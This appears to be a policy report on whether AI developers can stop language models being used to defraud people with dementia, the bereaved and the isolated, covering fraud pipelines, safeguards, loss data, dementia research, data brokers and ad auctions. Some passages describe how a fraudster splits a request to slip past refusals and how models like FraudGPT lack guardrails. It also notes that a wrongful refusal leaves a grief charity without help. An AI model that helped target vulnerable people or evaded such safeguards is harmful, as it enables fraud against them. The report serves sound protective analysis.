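# Whether AI developers can stop their models being used to target people with dementia, the bereaved and the isolated

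## How a message reaches a vulnerable person, and who handles it

*Cognitively vulnerable* people are less able than usual to judge an offer or resist pressure. The cause may be lasting, as with dementia, or temporary, as fresh grief usually is, and isolation can leave a person with nobody to ask for a second opinion. Sellers and criminals looked for such people long before AI, through death notices, mailing lists and cold calls. Now a large language model, a program that produces text in answer to written instructions, can write their letters, emails and phone scripts.

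The company that makes an AI model and offers it to others is the *developer* ("provider" in EU law). A business or person who uses the model to build a service or produce messages is the developer's *customer* ("deployer" in EU law). The *recipient* is whoever receives the customer's letter, advertisement or call, or talks to its chatbot. Recipients usually have no dealings with the developer and may never learn that a model was involved. Whether developers can detect customers who prey on vulnerable recipients, and whether they should try, depends a good deal on how these parties and several others divide the work.

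For example, a customer might ask a model for fifty versions of a warm letter to homeowners over 75 who lost a spouse in the last six months. The customer could be a charity that runs free grief groups. It could also be a licensed seller of annuities, which turn a lump sum into a regular income and may or may not suit someone newly widowed. Or it could be a fraudster who plans to tell each reader that a relative left an unclaimed inheritance and that a fee will release it. Their requests would look almost alike because all three want a sympathetic tone, plain words, some mention of the loss and a phone number.

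### From personal data to the next list

The letter is part of a six-step process: collecting personal data, using it to select a group of people, writing a message, sending it through a channel, receiving responses, and using those responses to choose the next recipients.

A sender who wants to reach recently widowed homeowners must first identify them. Property records show who owns a house, commercial files often hold ages, and newspapers print death notices. A *data broker*, a firm that buys and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct dealings, can combine these records in one database. Senders can also research targets themselves, which takes time but no money. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), written for a Senate hearing by a lawyer and former US homeland security official, describes how romance scammers often read a target's social media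 and dating profiles before making contact.

The broker or the customer then selects a *segment*, a group of people in a larger database who share a trait or seem likely to respond. The segment in the example is homeowners over 75 who were widowed within the past six months, and an ordinary database search can find them without a language model. The developer learns about the segment only if the customer describes it in the request, as this customer does.

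Writing the message is the step that involves the AI developer. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026), generic phishing emails (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to extract money or information) used to be easier to spot because of their bad grammar and awkward wording. Few of them worked, so criminals had to send enormous numbers. The committee cites research in which 54% of recipients clicked on personalised emails that AI had produced without human help. Emails by human experts did equally well, while generic ones managed 12%. These figures show that the model removes a bottleneck in writing, but they are weaker evidence of harm, because a click is still far from a payment. The committee also repeats an estimate that AI helps to create over 82% of phishing emails. The estimate comes from KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing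 training and has some interest in a high number. A competent copywriter could always have written the fifty letters in the example, but the model makes them cheap enough to tailor each one to its reader.

The message then has to go through the post, an email service, a phone network, or an advertising platform such as a social media site. Ferraro distinguishes "broadcast falsity", his term for one fake message sent widely, from one-to-one contact aimed at a particular victim. The difference affects who chooses the recipients, because a letter-writer supplies the addresses, while an advertising platform's software largely determines who sees a broadcast advertisement.

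The channel that does the most damage depends on the victim's age. *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, found that in 2024 people aged 60 and over reported losing the most money in total to frauds that began on social media. Phone frauds cost each victim more, with a median loss of $2,210 against $650 for social media. Among people over 80, phone calls came first in both the number of losses and the total amount lost, with social media a distant second. Fraud therefore reaches the oldest people more often through a phone company than through an advertising platform, and a language model may have contributed only the caller's script. Phone frauds can also use other AI tools, such as voice cloning. The Senate committee describes an 82-year-old woman in Florida who gave a courier more than $15,000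 in cash after hearing a cloned voice that seemed to be her daughter, crying after a car accident. If a text model had also written the script, the fraud would have used tools from two developers.

The recipient may throw the letter away, ring the number, or pay. Payment involves another set of companies. The FTC found that older people's largest reported losses in 2024 were by bank transfer, followed by cryptocurrency. In many frauds, the response starts a long exchange. Romance scammers, in Ferraro's account, build trust gradually while the victim develops real feelings. The Senate committee describes a 66-year-old Californian who believed she was in love with a television actor. She sent the scammer over $81,000 and sold her home for far less than it was worth, and most of the proceeds also went to the scammer. In such cases, the message, channel and response steps repeat for weeks or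 months, and each reply gives the sender more personal data to use.

Finally, senders can use the responses to choose whom to target next. A sender who posts fifty versions of a letter can see which version brought calls and what sort of person rang. The next list then favours people who resemble the callers, whatever made those callers respond. Advertising platforms automate this by showing an advertisement to more people like those who reacted to it. The FTC (2026) announced in September that it was seeking comment on whether to update its rule against impersonating governments and businesses to address the platforms' part in promoting such scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) reports that the agency argues in the notice that platforms have amplified impersonation scams and earn money from optimising advertisements whether or not the advertiser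 is legitimate. The rulemaking is at an early stage, and the agency has not yet proposed specific changes.

A fraudster who works alone may carry out nearly all of these steps, relying on others only for the model and the phone line. A large marketing campaign can involve a different company at each step. The developer does not pick the recipients, deliver the message or receive the money in either case.

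### Two kinds of safeguard

A developer that wants to catch misuse at its own step can work at two levels.

A *model-level safeguard* judges a single request or answer. One form is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines certain kinds of request. Another is a filter, a separate program that reads the request or the draft answer and blocks it if the text looks harmful. These safeguards act before the letter exists. However, they can judge only the text, which in the example is a request for a kind letter to bereaved people. They could detect the fraud if the fraudster asked the model to mention a release fee for an unclaimed inheritance, but he can just as easily ask only for the condolences and add the part about the inheritance himself.

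*Account-level detection* looks for abuse in a customer's pattern of use over time. The fraudster might come back a week later for a reply to a widow who has doubts, then for a notice in the style of a law firm, then for a phone script about a second fee. Each request could have an innocent explanation, but together they look suspicious and quite unlike the charity's requests, which would probably be mostly meeting reminders and thank-you notes to volunteers. The first letters may reach their readers before a pattern forms. The developer also has to keep and examine records of what its customers write, though most of them have done nothing wrong.

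The annuity seller is a hard case for both methods, because whether the seller does wrong depends on whether the contract suits the widow and how hard the salesperson presses her. Most of that happens on the phone or in her home.

Both safeguards also depend on the customer using a model the developer runs. Anybody can download the files of an *open-weight model* and run it without the developer seeing its use. Criminals can also buy a model built for fraud. The Senate committee describes FraudGPT, a language model without ethical guardrails that writes phishing emails and scam pages, sold for $200 a month to $1,700 a year. If a mainstream model refuses to write the grief letter, a fraudster can use one of these models instead. The charity has no reason to buy a tool like FraudGPT, so a wrongful refusal leaves it without help.

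### How much money people lose, and what the figures count

The FTC reports to Congress every year on fraud against people aged 60 and over. Its newest report came out on October 19, 2026. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) summarises it. The FBI keeps a separate count through its Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Amount | Year | What it counts | Source |
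|---|---|---|---|
| About $600 million | 2020 | Losses that people 60 and over reported to the FTC's complaint database | FTC |
| About $2.4 billion | 2024 | The same | FTC |
| About $3.0 billion | 2025 | The same | Rijo |
| $10.1 to $81.5 billion | 2024 | The FTC's estimate for people 60 and over, including losses nobody reported | FTC |
| $13.3 to $119.5 billion | 2025 | The same | Rijo |
| $7.7 billion | 2025 | Losses of people 60 and over in complaints to the FBI's center | Senate Special Committee on Aging |
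| $893 million | 2025 | Losses at all ages in more than 22,000 AI-related complaints to the FBI's center | Senate Special Committee on Aging |

The reported losses are a minimum because most victims never complain to any agency. Giving one's age on an FTC complaint is also optional, and only about 46% of the fraud reports in 2025 included it.

The estimates vary so widely because nobody knows how many people with very large losses report them. For the upper figure in 2024, the FTC assumed that its database captures 2% of the money lost in losses under $1,000 and 6.7% in larger ones. Reported losses at all ages were $154 million in the smaller group and $12.6 billion in the larger. Dividing by those rates gives about $196 billion, of which the agency attributes $81.5 billion to people 60 and over. The 6.7% comes from a study that compared customer records in nine FTC cases with the complaints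 on file, and the average loss was below $10,000 in all nine. Yet losses above $100,000 made up 68% of what older people reported losing in 2024. The upper figure therefore applies the 6.7% rate to very large losses, for which nobody has measured a reporting rate. The lower figure assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more filed a report, which is hard to believe because shame keeps many victims from reporting. The true sum is probably between the two, and the data don't narrow it much further.

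The fivefold rise in reported losses since 2020 reflects larger individual losses much more than it reflects more victims. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older people's reports that included a loss grew by 59%, while the total amount lost quadrupled. In 2025, the 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the total, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

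Adding the FBI's $7.7 billion to the FTC's $3 billion would double-count losses from people who complained to both agencies. The FTC leaves the FBI center's complaints out of its age breakdown because the two agencies record age in different bands. The AI figure is the least reliable figure for this report. It is about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that Americans reported for 2025, but a complaint is unlikely to get the AI label unless someone noticed or suspected AI. People may well recognize a fake celebrity video after losing their money, but they have no reason to wonder who wrote a well-written letter.

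None of these totals counts people with dementia, the bereaved or the isolated separately. The FTC divides its data by age, type of fraud, method of contact and method of payment, and the FBI totals here are broken down by age or by the use of AI. Age is a poor substitute, since older adults report losing money to fraud at a lower rate than younger adults do. The closest sign of impairment in the data is who filed the report. In 2024 somebody else, such as an adult child or a caretaker, submitted about 16% of the reports for people over 80, a far higher share than for any other age group. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, against $1,650 for all reports for people over 80. Some of those victims presumably had dementia. Others may have been ill, embarrassed or without a computer, and families may be more likely to step in when the loss is large.

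The figures also cover only fraud and other crime. If the annuity seller persuades a grieving widow to lock her savings into a lawful contract that she doesn't understand, and she never complains of fraud, none of them includes her loss.

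## What cognitive vulnerability is and how far data can reveal it

Cognitive vulnerability means judging offers or resisting pressure less well than usual. For a grieving widow, "usual" means how well she did so a year earlier. For a man with a lifelong intellectual disability, who has no such earlier point of comparison, it means what a seller can normally expect of an adult buyer. Vulnerability also depends on the offer and its timing. The widow may recognise a fake parcel notice and still sign whatever an insurance agent puts in front of her in the week after the funeral.

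Cognitive vulnerability differs from old age, since most old people judge offers perfectly well. It also differs from a diagnosis. Many people with early dementia have never been diagnosed, while someone diagnosed with mild disease may still spot a crude scam. Legal incapacity is much narrower. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an assessor asks whether a person can make a particular decision at the time it arises. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. The same woman may therefore have the capacity to buy a coat but not to sell her house. An unwise decision alone does not prove incapacity under the Act. The grieving widow would almost certainly pass the test, so rules about incapacity would not protect her.

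### Dementia

Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, reasoning and other mental abilities, and it usually worsens over years. Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. People with dementia may miss the signs of deceit, and many fail to notice their own decline. The review *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer’s Disease Spectrum* (2026) describes research in which almost half of patients with mild Alzheimer's overestimated their memory and still did so after seeing their test results. A warning about scams is unlikely to help someone who is sure nothing is wrong. The review's findings on self-awareness are mixed for mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline that sometimes precedes dementia.

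Judgement may start to slip years before a diagnosis. Boyle and colleagues (2019), at Rush University in Chicago, gave a questionnaire about scams to 935 people without dementia, whose average age was 81 according to NEJM Journal Watch. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* describes five questions on matters such as willingness to listen to sales pitches and to consider risky investments. The participants then took cognitive tests every year, for six years on average. By the end, 152 had developed Alzheimer's dementia and another 255 had mild cognitive impairment. The health journalist Lisa Rapaport reported that low scam awareness was associated with a 56% higher risk of Alzheimer's and a 47% higher risk of mild impairment. Rush's own account gives double the risk, which may be because it compares people further apart on the scale.

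A later paper from Rush, *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*, covers 1,092 people, 188 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia over about five years. Its statistical model estimates an average age of onset of 90.9 for highly susceptible people and 98.2 for the least susceptible. Existing cognitive decline also seems to raise susceptibility. In *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* (2012), people without dementia whose cognition had declined faster were more susceptible to scams. A rate of decline one standard deviation faster had about the same effect as being five years older.

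All three studies measured susceptibility by asking people about themselves. Ji and Shroff (2019), in *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia*, point out that the 2019 study's questionnaire cannot predict what will happen to an individual, and that the researchers did not check the answers against real victimisation.

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues came closer to real behaviour. They invented a government agency and used its name to contact 644 participants in a long-running Rush study, who were nearly 86 on average. By letter, email and phone, they warned each person of unusual activity on their retirement benefits file. Of these people, 441 neither answered the calls nor rang back, and 97 responded but were sceptical. The other 106, or 16.4%, went along with the caller, and nearly three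 quarters of them gave personal information.

Only 15 of those 106 people had dementia. Overall, participants with dementia went along with the caller about as often as the rest (18% against 16%), but they were less likely to come to the phone. Among those who did, 15 of the 19 with dementia went along (79%), compared with 91 of the 184 without it (49%). Dementia therefore seems to matter a good deal once a conversation has begun, though 19 people are too few to say how much. The participants were also mostly white and well educated, and nobody asked them for money.

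The evidence on milder impairment conflicts. Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021), in *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, report from Japan that even slight decline raises the risk. *Practical judgment in aging* (2026) compared 93 older Americans in three groups of about 30. People who complained of memory trouble scored as more vulnerable to financial exploitation than unimpaired people, but people diagnosed with mild impairment did not. The groups did not differ on a second scale, which measures susceptibility to scams. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

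### Bereavement and isolation

Grief can disturb sleep and concentration, and it often coincides with large financial decisions. A widow may have to deal with a life insurance payment, a pension and a house within weeks of losing the person who used to handle the money. For most people the worst of the grief eases over months. Psychiatrists in the US diagnose prolonged grief disorder in adults only when severe symptoms last at least a year after the death, and roughly one bereaved adult in ten seems to develop it. So the vulnerable period usually ends, but no single end date applies to everyone.

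Recently bereaved people may lose more money to fraud, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Many surveys record only whether a respondent is widowed, so a woman whose husband died last month is grouped with one whose husband died twenty years ago. Averaging across that group hides any effect of recent grief.

Isolation means having few contacts, while loneliness is the feeling of having too few. Either can last for decades or end with a move to a new town. An isolated person lacks a second opinion and, if also lonely, may be glad of a stranger's phone call. In a national survey of older Americans, Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson (2013) found that 14% of those with the most symptoms of depression and the least satisfying social lives said they had suffered fraud in the past five years, against about 4% of everyone else. Respondents described their social lives and past fraud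 at the same time, so the fraud may have caused some of the unhappiness.

Yu and colleagues found no such link. Average loneliness was practically the same among people who went along with the fake agency, people who were sceptical and people who never responded. The two results may be compatible, because loneliness may make people vulnerable mainly to particular kinds of approach. A romance scammer offers a lonely person companionship, whereas a call about a benefits file does not, so loneliness gives them little extra reason to stay on the line.

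Scammers can also isolate their victims. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) describes a complaint about a Michigan woman in her 70s who lost $175,000 to someone posing as Johnny Depp. The scammers told her to keep the payments secret from her family, and the secrecy cut her off from relatives who could have advised her.

### Age as a stand-in

Age is much easier to find in a database than grief or dementia, so sellers and regulators tend to use it instead. The FTC's complaint data show that it is a poor substitute for them. In 2025, people aged 60 and over were 14% less likely than those aged 18 to 59 to report losing money to fraud (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*).

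That average covers large differences between types of fraud. Older people were 48% more likely to report losing money to a romance scam, 112% more likely for a prize or sweepstakes scam, and more than four times as likely for a tech-support scam, in which a caller or pop-up message invents a computer fault. They were less likely to lose money when shopping online. Some of these differences probably reflect who shops online or feels unsure about computers, and have little to do with impairment.

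Older victims lose more. The median reported loss in 2025 was about $900 for people 60 and over and $2,000 for those 80 and over. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, reports that the median in the 2024 data was $1,000 for people in their 70s and about $417 for people in their 20s. But older victims may lose more only because they have more to lose. Novak notes that baby boomers, now aged 62 to 80, hold about 51% of the nation's wealth and millennials 11%. People over 80 also hold about 11%, but there are far fewer of them than millennials, so each has much more on average. To separate the effect of wealth from that of weak judgement, researchers would need losses as a share of each victim's savings, which the complaints don't include.

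Complaints are also a skewed sample. The FTC observes that older people file many more reports about frauds they spotted before losing money, and suggests that they may be better at avoiding losses, more willing to report, or both. If they are more willing to report, their true rate of loss is even lower than complaints suggest. But people with dementia may not report a fraud because they don't know it happened. Unlike the complaints, an AARP survey found higher rates among older people: 41% of Americans aged 50 and over said they had been fraud victims, against 35% of those aged 18 to 49, although the older group has had more years in which to be defrauded.

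An age limit would be a poor way for a company to decide whom to protect. A limit of 60 would include millions of people with sound judgement and leave out a 45-year-old widower. Even among the participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment, who were nearly 86 on average, only about one in eight had dementia.

### What spending and language give away

The three causes of vulnerability differ widely in how easily data can reveal them. A death is a public event, so an outsider can find the recently bereaved without inferring anything. Living alone is a rough sign of isolation, and many databases record who shares an address. Dementia is the hardest to see, since a doctor's records are confidential and the patient may not know they have it. An outsider has to infer it from behaviour or buy a list of patients from somebody who already knows.

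Money trouble is one possible sign of dementia. Nicholas and colleagues (2021) linked the credit records of more than 80,000 older Americans who lived alone to their records in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people over 65. Six years before their diagnosis, people with dementia were already missing bill payments, but only slightly more often, at 7.7% against 7.3% of similar people who were never diagnosed. The gap grew to one percentage point around the time of diagnosis. Gresenz and colleagues (2024), in research for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also found that credit scores fall and late payments increase in the years before a diagnosis.

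This pattern is real across thousands of people but almost useless for judging one person, because at the six-year mark a missed payment was nearly as common among people who stayed well. A bank that sees every transaction might do better, since it could notice that a customer has paid the same bill twice or withdrawn cash at odd hours, but an AI developer normally sees none of this.

Language looks more promising at first. People with Alzheimer's tend to pause more, use vaguer words and lose the thread of a sentence, and a program can learn to recognise these features from recordings of patients and healthy people. Luz and colleagues (2020) ran a competition in which teams used recordings of 156 people describing the same picture to distinguish those with Alzheimer's from those without. The best entry was right about 90% of the time. Predicting the disease is harder. Amini and colleagues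 (2024) used transcripts of interviews with 166 people who had mild cognitive impairment to predict who would develop Alzheimer's within six years, with about 78% accuracy. Since 90 of the 166 did, a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 54% of the time.

There are good reasons to doubt that such figures would hold for ordinary chat text. The volunteers in the competition all did the same task, so differences in their speech stood out, whereas chatbot users write about everything from recipes to tax. Typed text also lacks the pauses of speech, spelling correction removes some of the mistakes, and a relative sometimes does the typing. A user who is tired or writing in a second language may produce the same short, vague sentences as someone with early dementia. Stronger models may overcome some of these problems, but testing that would require chat logs from people whose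 diagnosis is known.

The share of people who have the condition matters even more than the detector's accuracy. Half of the people in the competition had Alzheimer's. Suppose instead that 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 users have dementia, and that a detector correctly classifies 80% of people with dementia and 80% of people without it. It would flag 80 people with dementia and 1,980 without, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. If 12.7% of the users had dementia, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, about 37% of the alarms would be correct.

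A detector this weak is still useful to a predator. In the second example, someone who posts letters to the flagged people reaches nearly three times as many people with dementia per letter as someone who posts them at random, and each mistake costs only a stamp. A company trying to protect people has to worry about each mistake, because a wrong flag might mean treating a competent adult as impaired. The same inference can therefore be useful for exploitation at a much lower accuracy than protection requires, which matters for whether developers should attempt it at all.

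### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable moments

Lawmakers often protect vulnerable people by naming groups. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans certain harmful uses of AI that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Dementia fits easily under disability, but a grieving 45-year-old with a good job doesn't fit comfortably into any of these categories.

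Helberger and colleagues (2022) think such lists start from a mistake. They argue that practically anyone can become vulnerable in digital markets, because the seller designs the setting in which people choose and can learn what each of them responds to. Some of the evidence on fraud supports them. Of the 106 people who went along with Yu and colleagues' fake agency, 91 did not have dementia. In the research that the Senate committee cites, more than half of the recipients clicked on AI-personalised emails. Almazora describes callers who coach their victims on what to tell bank employees, which defeats a safeguard that would otherwise protect people whose judgement has briefly failed.

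But the argument goes too far if it implies that everyone is equally vulnerable. A healthy person who has been fooled can often recover after a warning, a night's sleep or a friend's advice. Someone with dementia may forget the warning or not believe that it applies to him. That difference is the reason for giving him more protection than other people.

A rule that names vulnerable groups is easy to state and makes clear that some people need extra care. But to apply it, a company must know who belongs to those groups, which gives it a reason to collect exactly the data that predators want. A rule about conduct would forbid anyone to use a known weakness against the person who has it, whatever its cause. It would cover the widower of 45 without anyone having to diagnose him, but an enforcer would have to show what the seller knew and intended. The evidence fits a conduct rule better, provided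 the rule names dementia as a clear case.

An age rule would catch the request for fifty letters to recently widowed homeowners over 75 whichever of the three possible customers made it, including the charity with its free grief groups. Under a conduct rule, age would matter less than the decision to write only to people widowed in the last six months, and the outcome would depend on what the customer intends to do with the recipients' grief.

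## How vulnerable people are singled out, by lists and by learning systems

The customer who asked for letters to recently widowed homeowners chose the recipients before the model wrote anything, but many vulnerable people receive fraudulent offers from senders who made no such choice. Some senders buy a list whose title names a weakness, such as a diagnosis. Others ask a data broker for the people most likely to reply, and a statistical model picks the names. A sender can also place an advertisement on a platform whose software shows it to people who tend to click, so nobody at either company has to describe the group the software finds. The recipient may lose the same amount of money in each case, but the cases differ in how far anyone intended to target vulnerable people and in what an investigator could later prove.

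### Lists that name the condition

Datamasters, a data broker in Texas, resold contact details sorted by illness. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) reproduces the company's catalogue, which offered 435,245 postal addresses, 247,113 phone numbers and 86,758 email addresses under the heading "Alzheimer's". Other headings included addiction, blindness and bladder control. Datamasters also sold lists of senior citizens and of homeowners with high-interest mortgages.

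Its website advertised consumer lists starting at $40 per thousand names for an order of 5,000, or $200 in total. The Alzheimer's names may have cost more.

Brokers often assemble health lists from surveys, subscriptions and purchases, so some of those addresses may belong to relatives, such as a daughter who bought a book about caring for her mother. But even if only half the names were right, the list would still be more accurate than the hypothetical chatbot detector described earlier, and at the starting price it would cost four cents a name.

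California fined Datamasters $45,000 in December 2025 for failing to register as a data broker, not for selling a list of people with Alzheimer's. The fine works out at $200 for each of the 225 days the company was unregistered, from February 1 to September 13, 2025, and would have been the same whatever its lists contained. The order also requires Datamasters to delete Californians' data and stop selling it, but doesn't stop the company from selling the addresses of people with Alzheimer's in the other 49 states.

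Smalley's *CPPA fines data broker selling lists of Alzheimer's patients* quotes Michael Macko, the agency's head of enforcement, calling the resale of such lists "a recipe for trouble". He was warning about what a buyer might do, and the order identifies no buyer who used the list for fraud. A maker of door alarms might want those addresses, or a clinic recruiting volunteers for a drug trial. The catalogue heading would prove that a buyer had selected people for their Alzheimer's, but an investigator would still have to find out why.

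### Models that predict who will pay

Datamasters also advertised 3,370 "Consumer Predictor Models", which estimate what people will buy next. A broker can use such a model without knowing anyone's diagnosis. It starts with people who have answered a particular kind of letter, looks for what they have in common, and searches its database for other people who share those traits. Charities find new donors this way. Who the model finds depends on which letter the first group answered.

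Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, ran such models on a database of 100 million US households. Its Direct to Consumer Unit sold the resulting lists to clients who sent out "sweepstakes" and "astrology" letters. The letters offered each reader a large prize he had supposedly won, or a psychic service meant for him alone, in return for a fee. People who paid received nothing of value. According to the Justice Department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*, Epsilon admitted that from July 2008 to July 2017 employees in the unit knowingly sold such clients lists with data on more than 30 million people. Charities and other honest clients supplied some of the data, and the fraudsters themselves supplied some.

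Epsilon could improve its next list by using fraudsters' records of who had paid to find similar people. The Justice Department's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* describes one client who bought nearly 100 lists and took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people. The average loss was only about $109, but more than 12,000 people paid more than 20 times. Anybody might fall for one prize letter, but someone who keeps paying after 20 prizes have failed to arrive very probably has trouble with memory or judgement, although the Justice Department's account includes no diagnoses.

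A mailing list can fill up with impaired people even when nobody selects for them. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 people on a list have dementia, and that 6% of them answer a prize letter, compared with 1% of everyone else. The letter brings 300 replies from people with dementia and 950 from others, so the share with dementia rises from 5% of the original list to 24% of those who replied. If the sender writes again only to those 1,250 people, and the two response rates stay the same, about 65% of the second set of replies will come from people with dementia.

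Those response rates are invented, and the result depends on the difference between them. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, one round of selection would hardly have changed the share of people with dementia, because they were less likely to come to the phone. Selection by letter may change it more, since a letter can be read later, but the court cases don't include response rates by diagnosis.

The brokers had been warned that vulnerable people were answering the letters. *Data Brokers, Elder Fraud, and Justice Department Investigations* (Simmons and Sherman, 2022) describes an email that an executive at another broker, Macromark, received around February 2012. In it, the owner of a mailing list turned down a prize offer, explaining that a man had written to him the day before to say that his wife, who had Alzheimer's, believed she had won. Macromark kept supplying lists for such letters.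 It had found that the best list for a fraudulent mailing was one of people who had already fallen for a similar letter. In 2015 an executive knew that the Iowa attorney general's office had warned the company about clients who were deceiving elderly people in the state. The next year an executive advised a fraudulent client on restructuring its business so that it could easily change names and avoid the attention of the police.

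At a third broker, KBM, the finance department temporarily blocked a sale. It found online complaints that the prospective client was a scam, and its controller refused the client credit. A vice president and the general manager of the unit that wanted the business persuaded the controller to relent, and KBM licensed the names of more than 100,000 people to the client. The same general manager had earlier seen another client's letter, which promised the reader a cheque for $45,000. "Who responds to this stuff??" he wrote to colleagues. "Obviously we have those people."

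| Company | Dealings with fraudsters | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 2008 to 2017 | Deferred prosecution agreement | $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims |
| Macromark | 2005 to 2016 | Guilty plea and three years' probation | $1 million in fines and forfeiture |
| KBM | 2012 to 2018 | Deferred prosecution agreement | $42 million for victims |

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors hold back a charge as long as the company keeps to agreed terms. Epsilon's payment was large, but only about 7% of the yearly revenue Simmons and Sherman estimate. Macromark paid about a tenth of the at least $9.5 million that victims lost through its lists.

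Steven Fritz Kessler, a former Epsilon vice president, pleaded guilty in 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data*. In 2024 a jury convicted Robert Reger, who had built the Direct to Consumer Unit, and David Lytle, who recruited clients for it. The judge sentenced Reger to ten years in prison and Lytle to four.

Simmons and Sherman complain that none of the three settlements made the companies change the models trained on victims' data. This is a serious gap. By 2024, Epsilon's fund had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 identified victims, but a model trained on their payments to fraudsters could still be used to find others like them. KBM's legitimate clients were also using data from the same system that had served the fraudsters.

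These companies did not need to record in a database that anyone had Alzheimer's. Prosecutors could still prove intent, because employees had read the letters, seen the complaints and written emails about both. An automated system can make similar predictions without anyone writing such emails.

### Advertising systems that learn from clicks

An advertiser can now get much of what Epsilon sold without speaking to a salesperson, by using a tool called a *lookalike audience*. The advertiser uploads a list of existing customers, usually their email addresses or phone numbers, and the platform matches these to user accounts. Software then identifies what distinguishes those users from the rest of the population, scores everyone else in the country for similarity, and offers the advertiser the closest matches, perhaps the top 1%. If the customers on the list paid a fee for an imaginary prize,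 the lookalike audience will be people who resemble them. The platform may not know what those customers bought.

An advertiser with no list still gets help from the delivery system, which decides who sees each advertisement. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has described its system in engineering posts. The County of Santa Clara, Meta's opponent in court, quotes these posts at length in its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026).

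The advertiser chooses a goal, such as clicks, sign-ups or purchases, and may limit the audience by age or place. Each time a user opens the app, a program named Andromeda cuts tens of millions of possible advertisements down to a few thousand that might suit that person. Larger models then rank those by predicted value, and the top-ranked advertisements enter an auction. The platform scores each one by roughly multiplying what the advertiser will pay for a result by the chance that this user will produce one, then adding something for the advertisement's quality. The user sees the advertisement with the highest score. The system records what the user does next and uses this to improve its predictions. A newer model, GEM, learns from a much longer history of how each person has interacted with advertisements and ordinary posts.

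An ad auction can single somebody out even if a fraudster leaves the audience open to every adult in the country. Suppose the fraudster bids $30 per sign-up for a fake grocery allowance, and a furniture shop bids $20 per sale. A retired man has clicked on similar offers before, so the system estimates a 2% chance that he will sign up for the allowance and a 1% chance that he will buy a garden chair. Ignoring ad quality, the allowance ad is worth 60 cents in his auction and the chair ad 20 cents, so he sees the allowance ad. His neighbour ignores such offers, so the system estimates only a 0.2% chance that she will sign up. The allowance ad is worth 6 cents in her auction, and she sees the chair ad.

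Meta's staff knew about this effect. A November 2025 Reuters story, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, draws on internal company documents. According to these documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match advertisements to a user's interests. A December 2024 document estimates that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud. Another estimates that these advertisements bring in about $7 billion a year.

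According to the same documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suspicious advertisers below that threshold had to pay more to win an auction. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that these penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

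The penalties probably reduce the number of people who see a scam, but they may not protect the people most likely to fall for it, because the scam disappears first from the screens of people less likely to respond. If a penalty halves the value of the fake allowance in the example, the value for the retired man drops to 30 cents, which still beats the chair. For someone with a 0.8% chance of signing up, it drops from 24 cents to 12, and that person would now see the chair instead of the scam.

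Stone said that the documents "present a selective view" of how Meta deals with fraud. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. His published replies don't address the point about repeat clicks. That point is limited as evidence, though, because the reporting doesn't show how many more scams a person sees after one click, or whether the people who click most are old, ill or grieving. Some people also click out of curiosity or by accident.

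### What the Medicare advertisements show

In May 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a study of scam advertisements about Medicare. According to the technology columnist Kurt Knutsson, researchers went through more than 90,000 advertisements in Meta's public library and identified the 30 Medicare scammers that had spent the most, who accounted for 42,984 of those advertisements. The advertisements promised grocery cards or monthly allowances, often with an invented deadline or a fake endorsement by a celebrity or politician. Some people who clicked had to give personal details, and others came under pressure to change their insurance plan.

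Users saw these advertisements 215 million times in the year to March 11, 2026, and people over 65 accounted for 73% of the views. The study also reports 185 million views by over-65s, which is more than 73% of 215 million. The 185 million probably includes views from earlier years. The 215 million views were nearly six times the total for all previous years, so the combined total is about 250 million, and 73% of that is close to 185 million.

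The scammers spent an estimated $12.4 million that year, or nearly six cents a view. Meta told Knutsson that it had removed over 159 million scam advertisements in the previous year, 92% of them before anyone complained. But in one example from the study, Meta rejected 48 of 86 identical advertisements and let the other 38 run.

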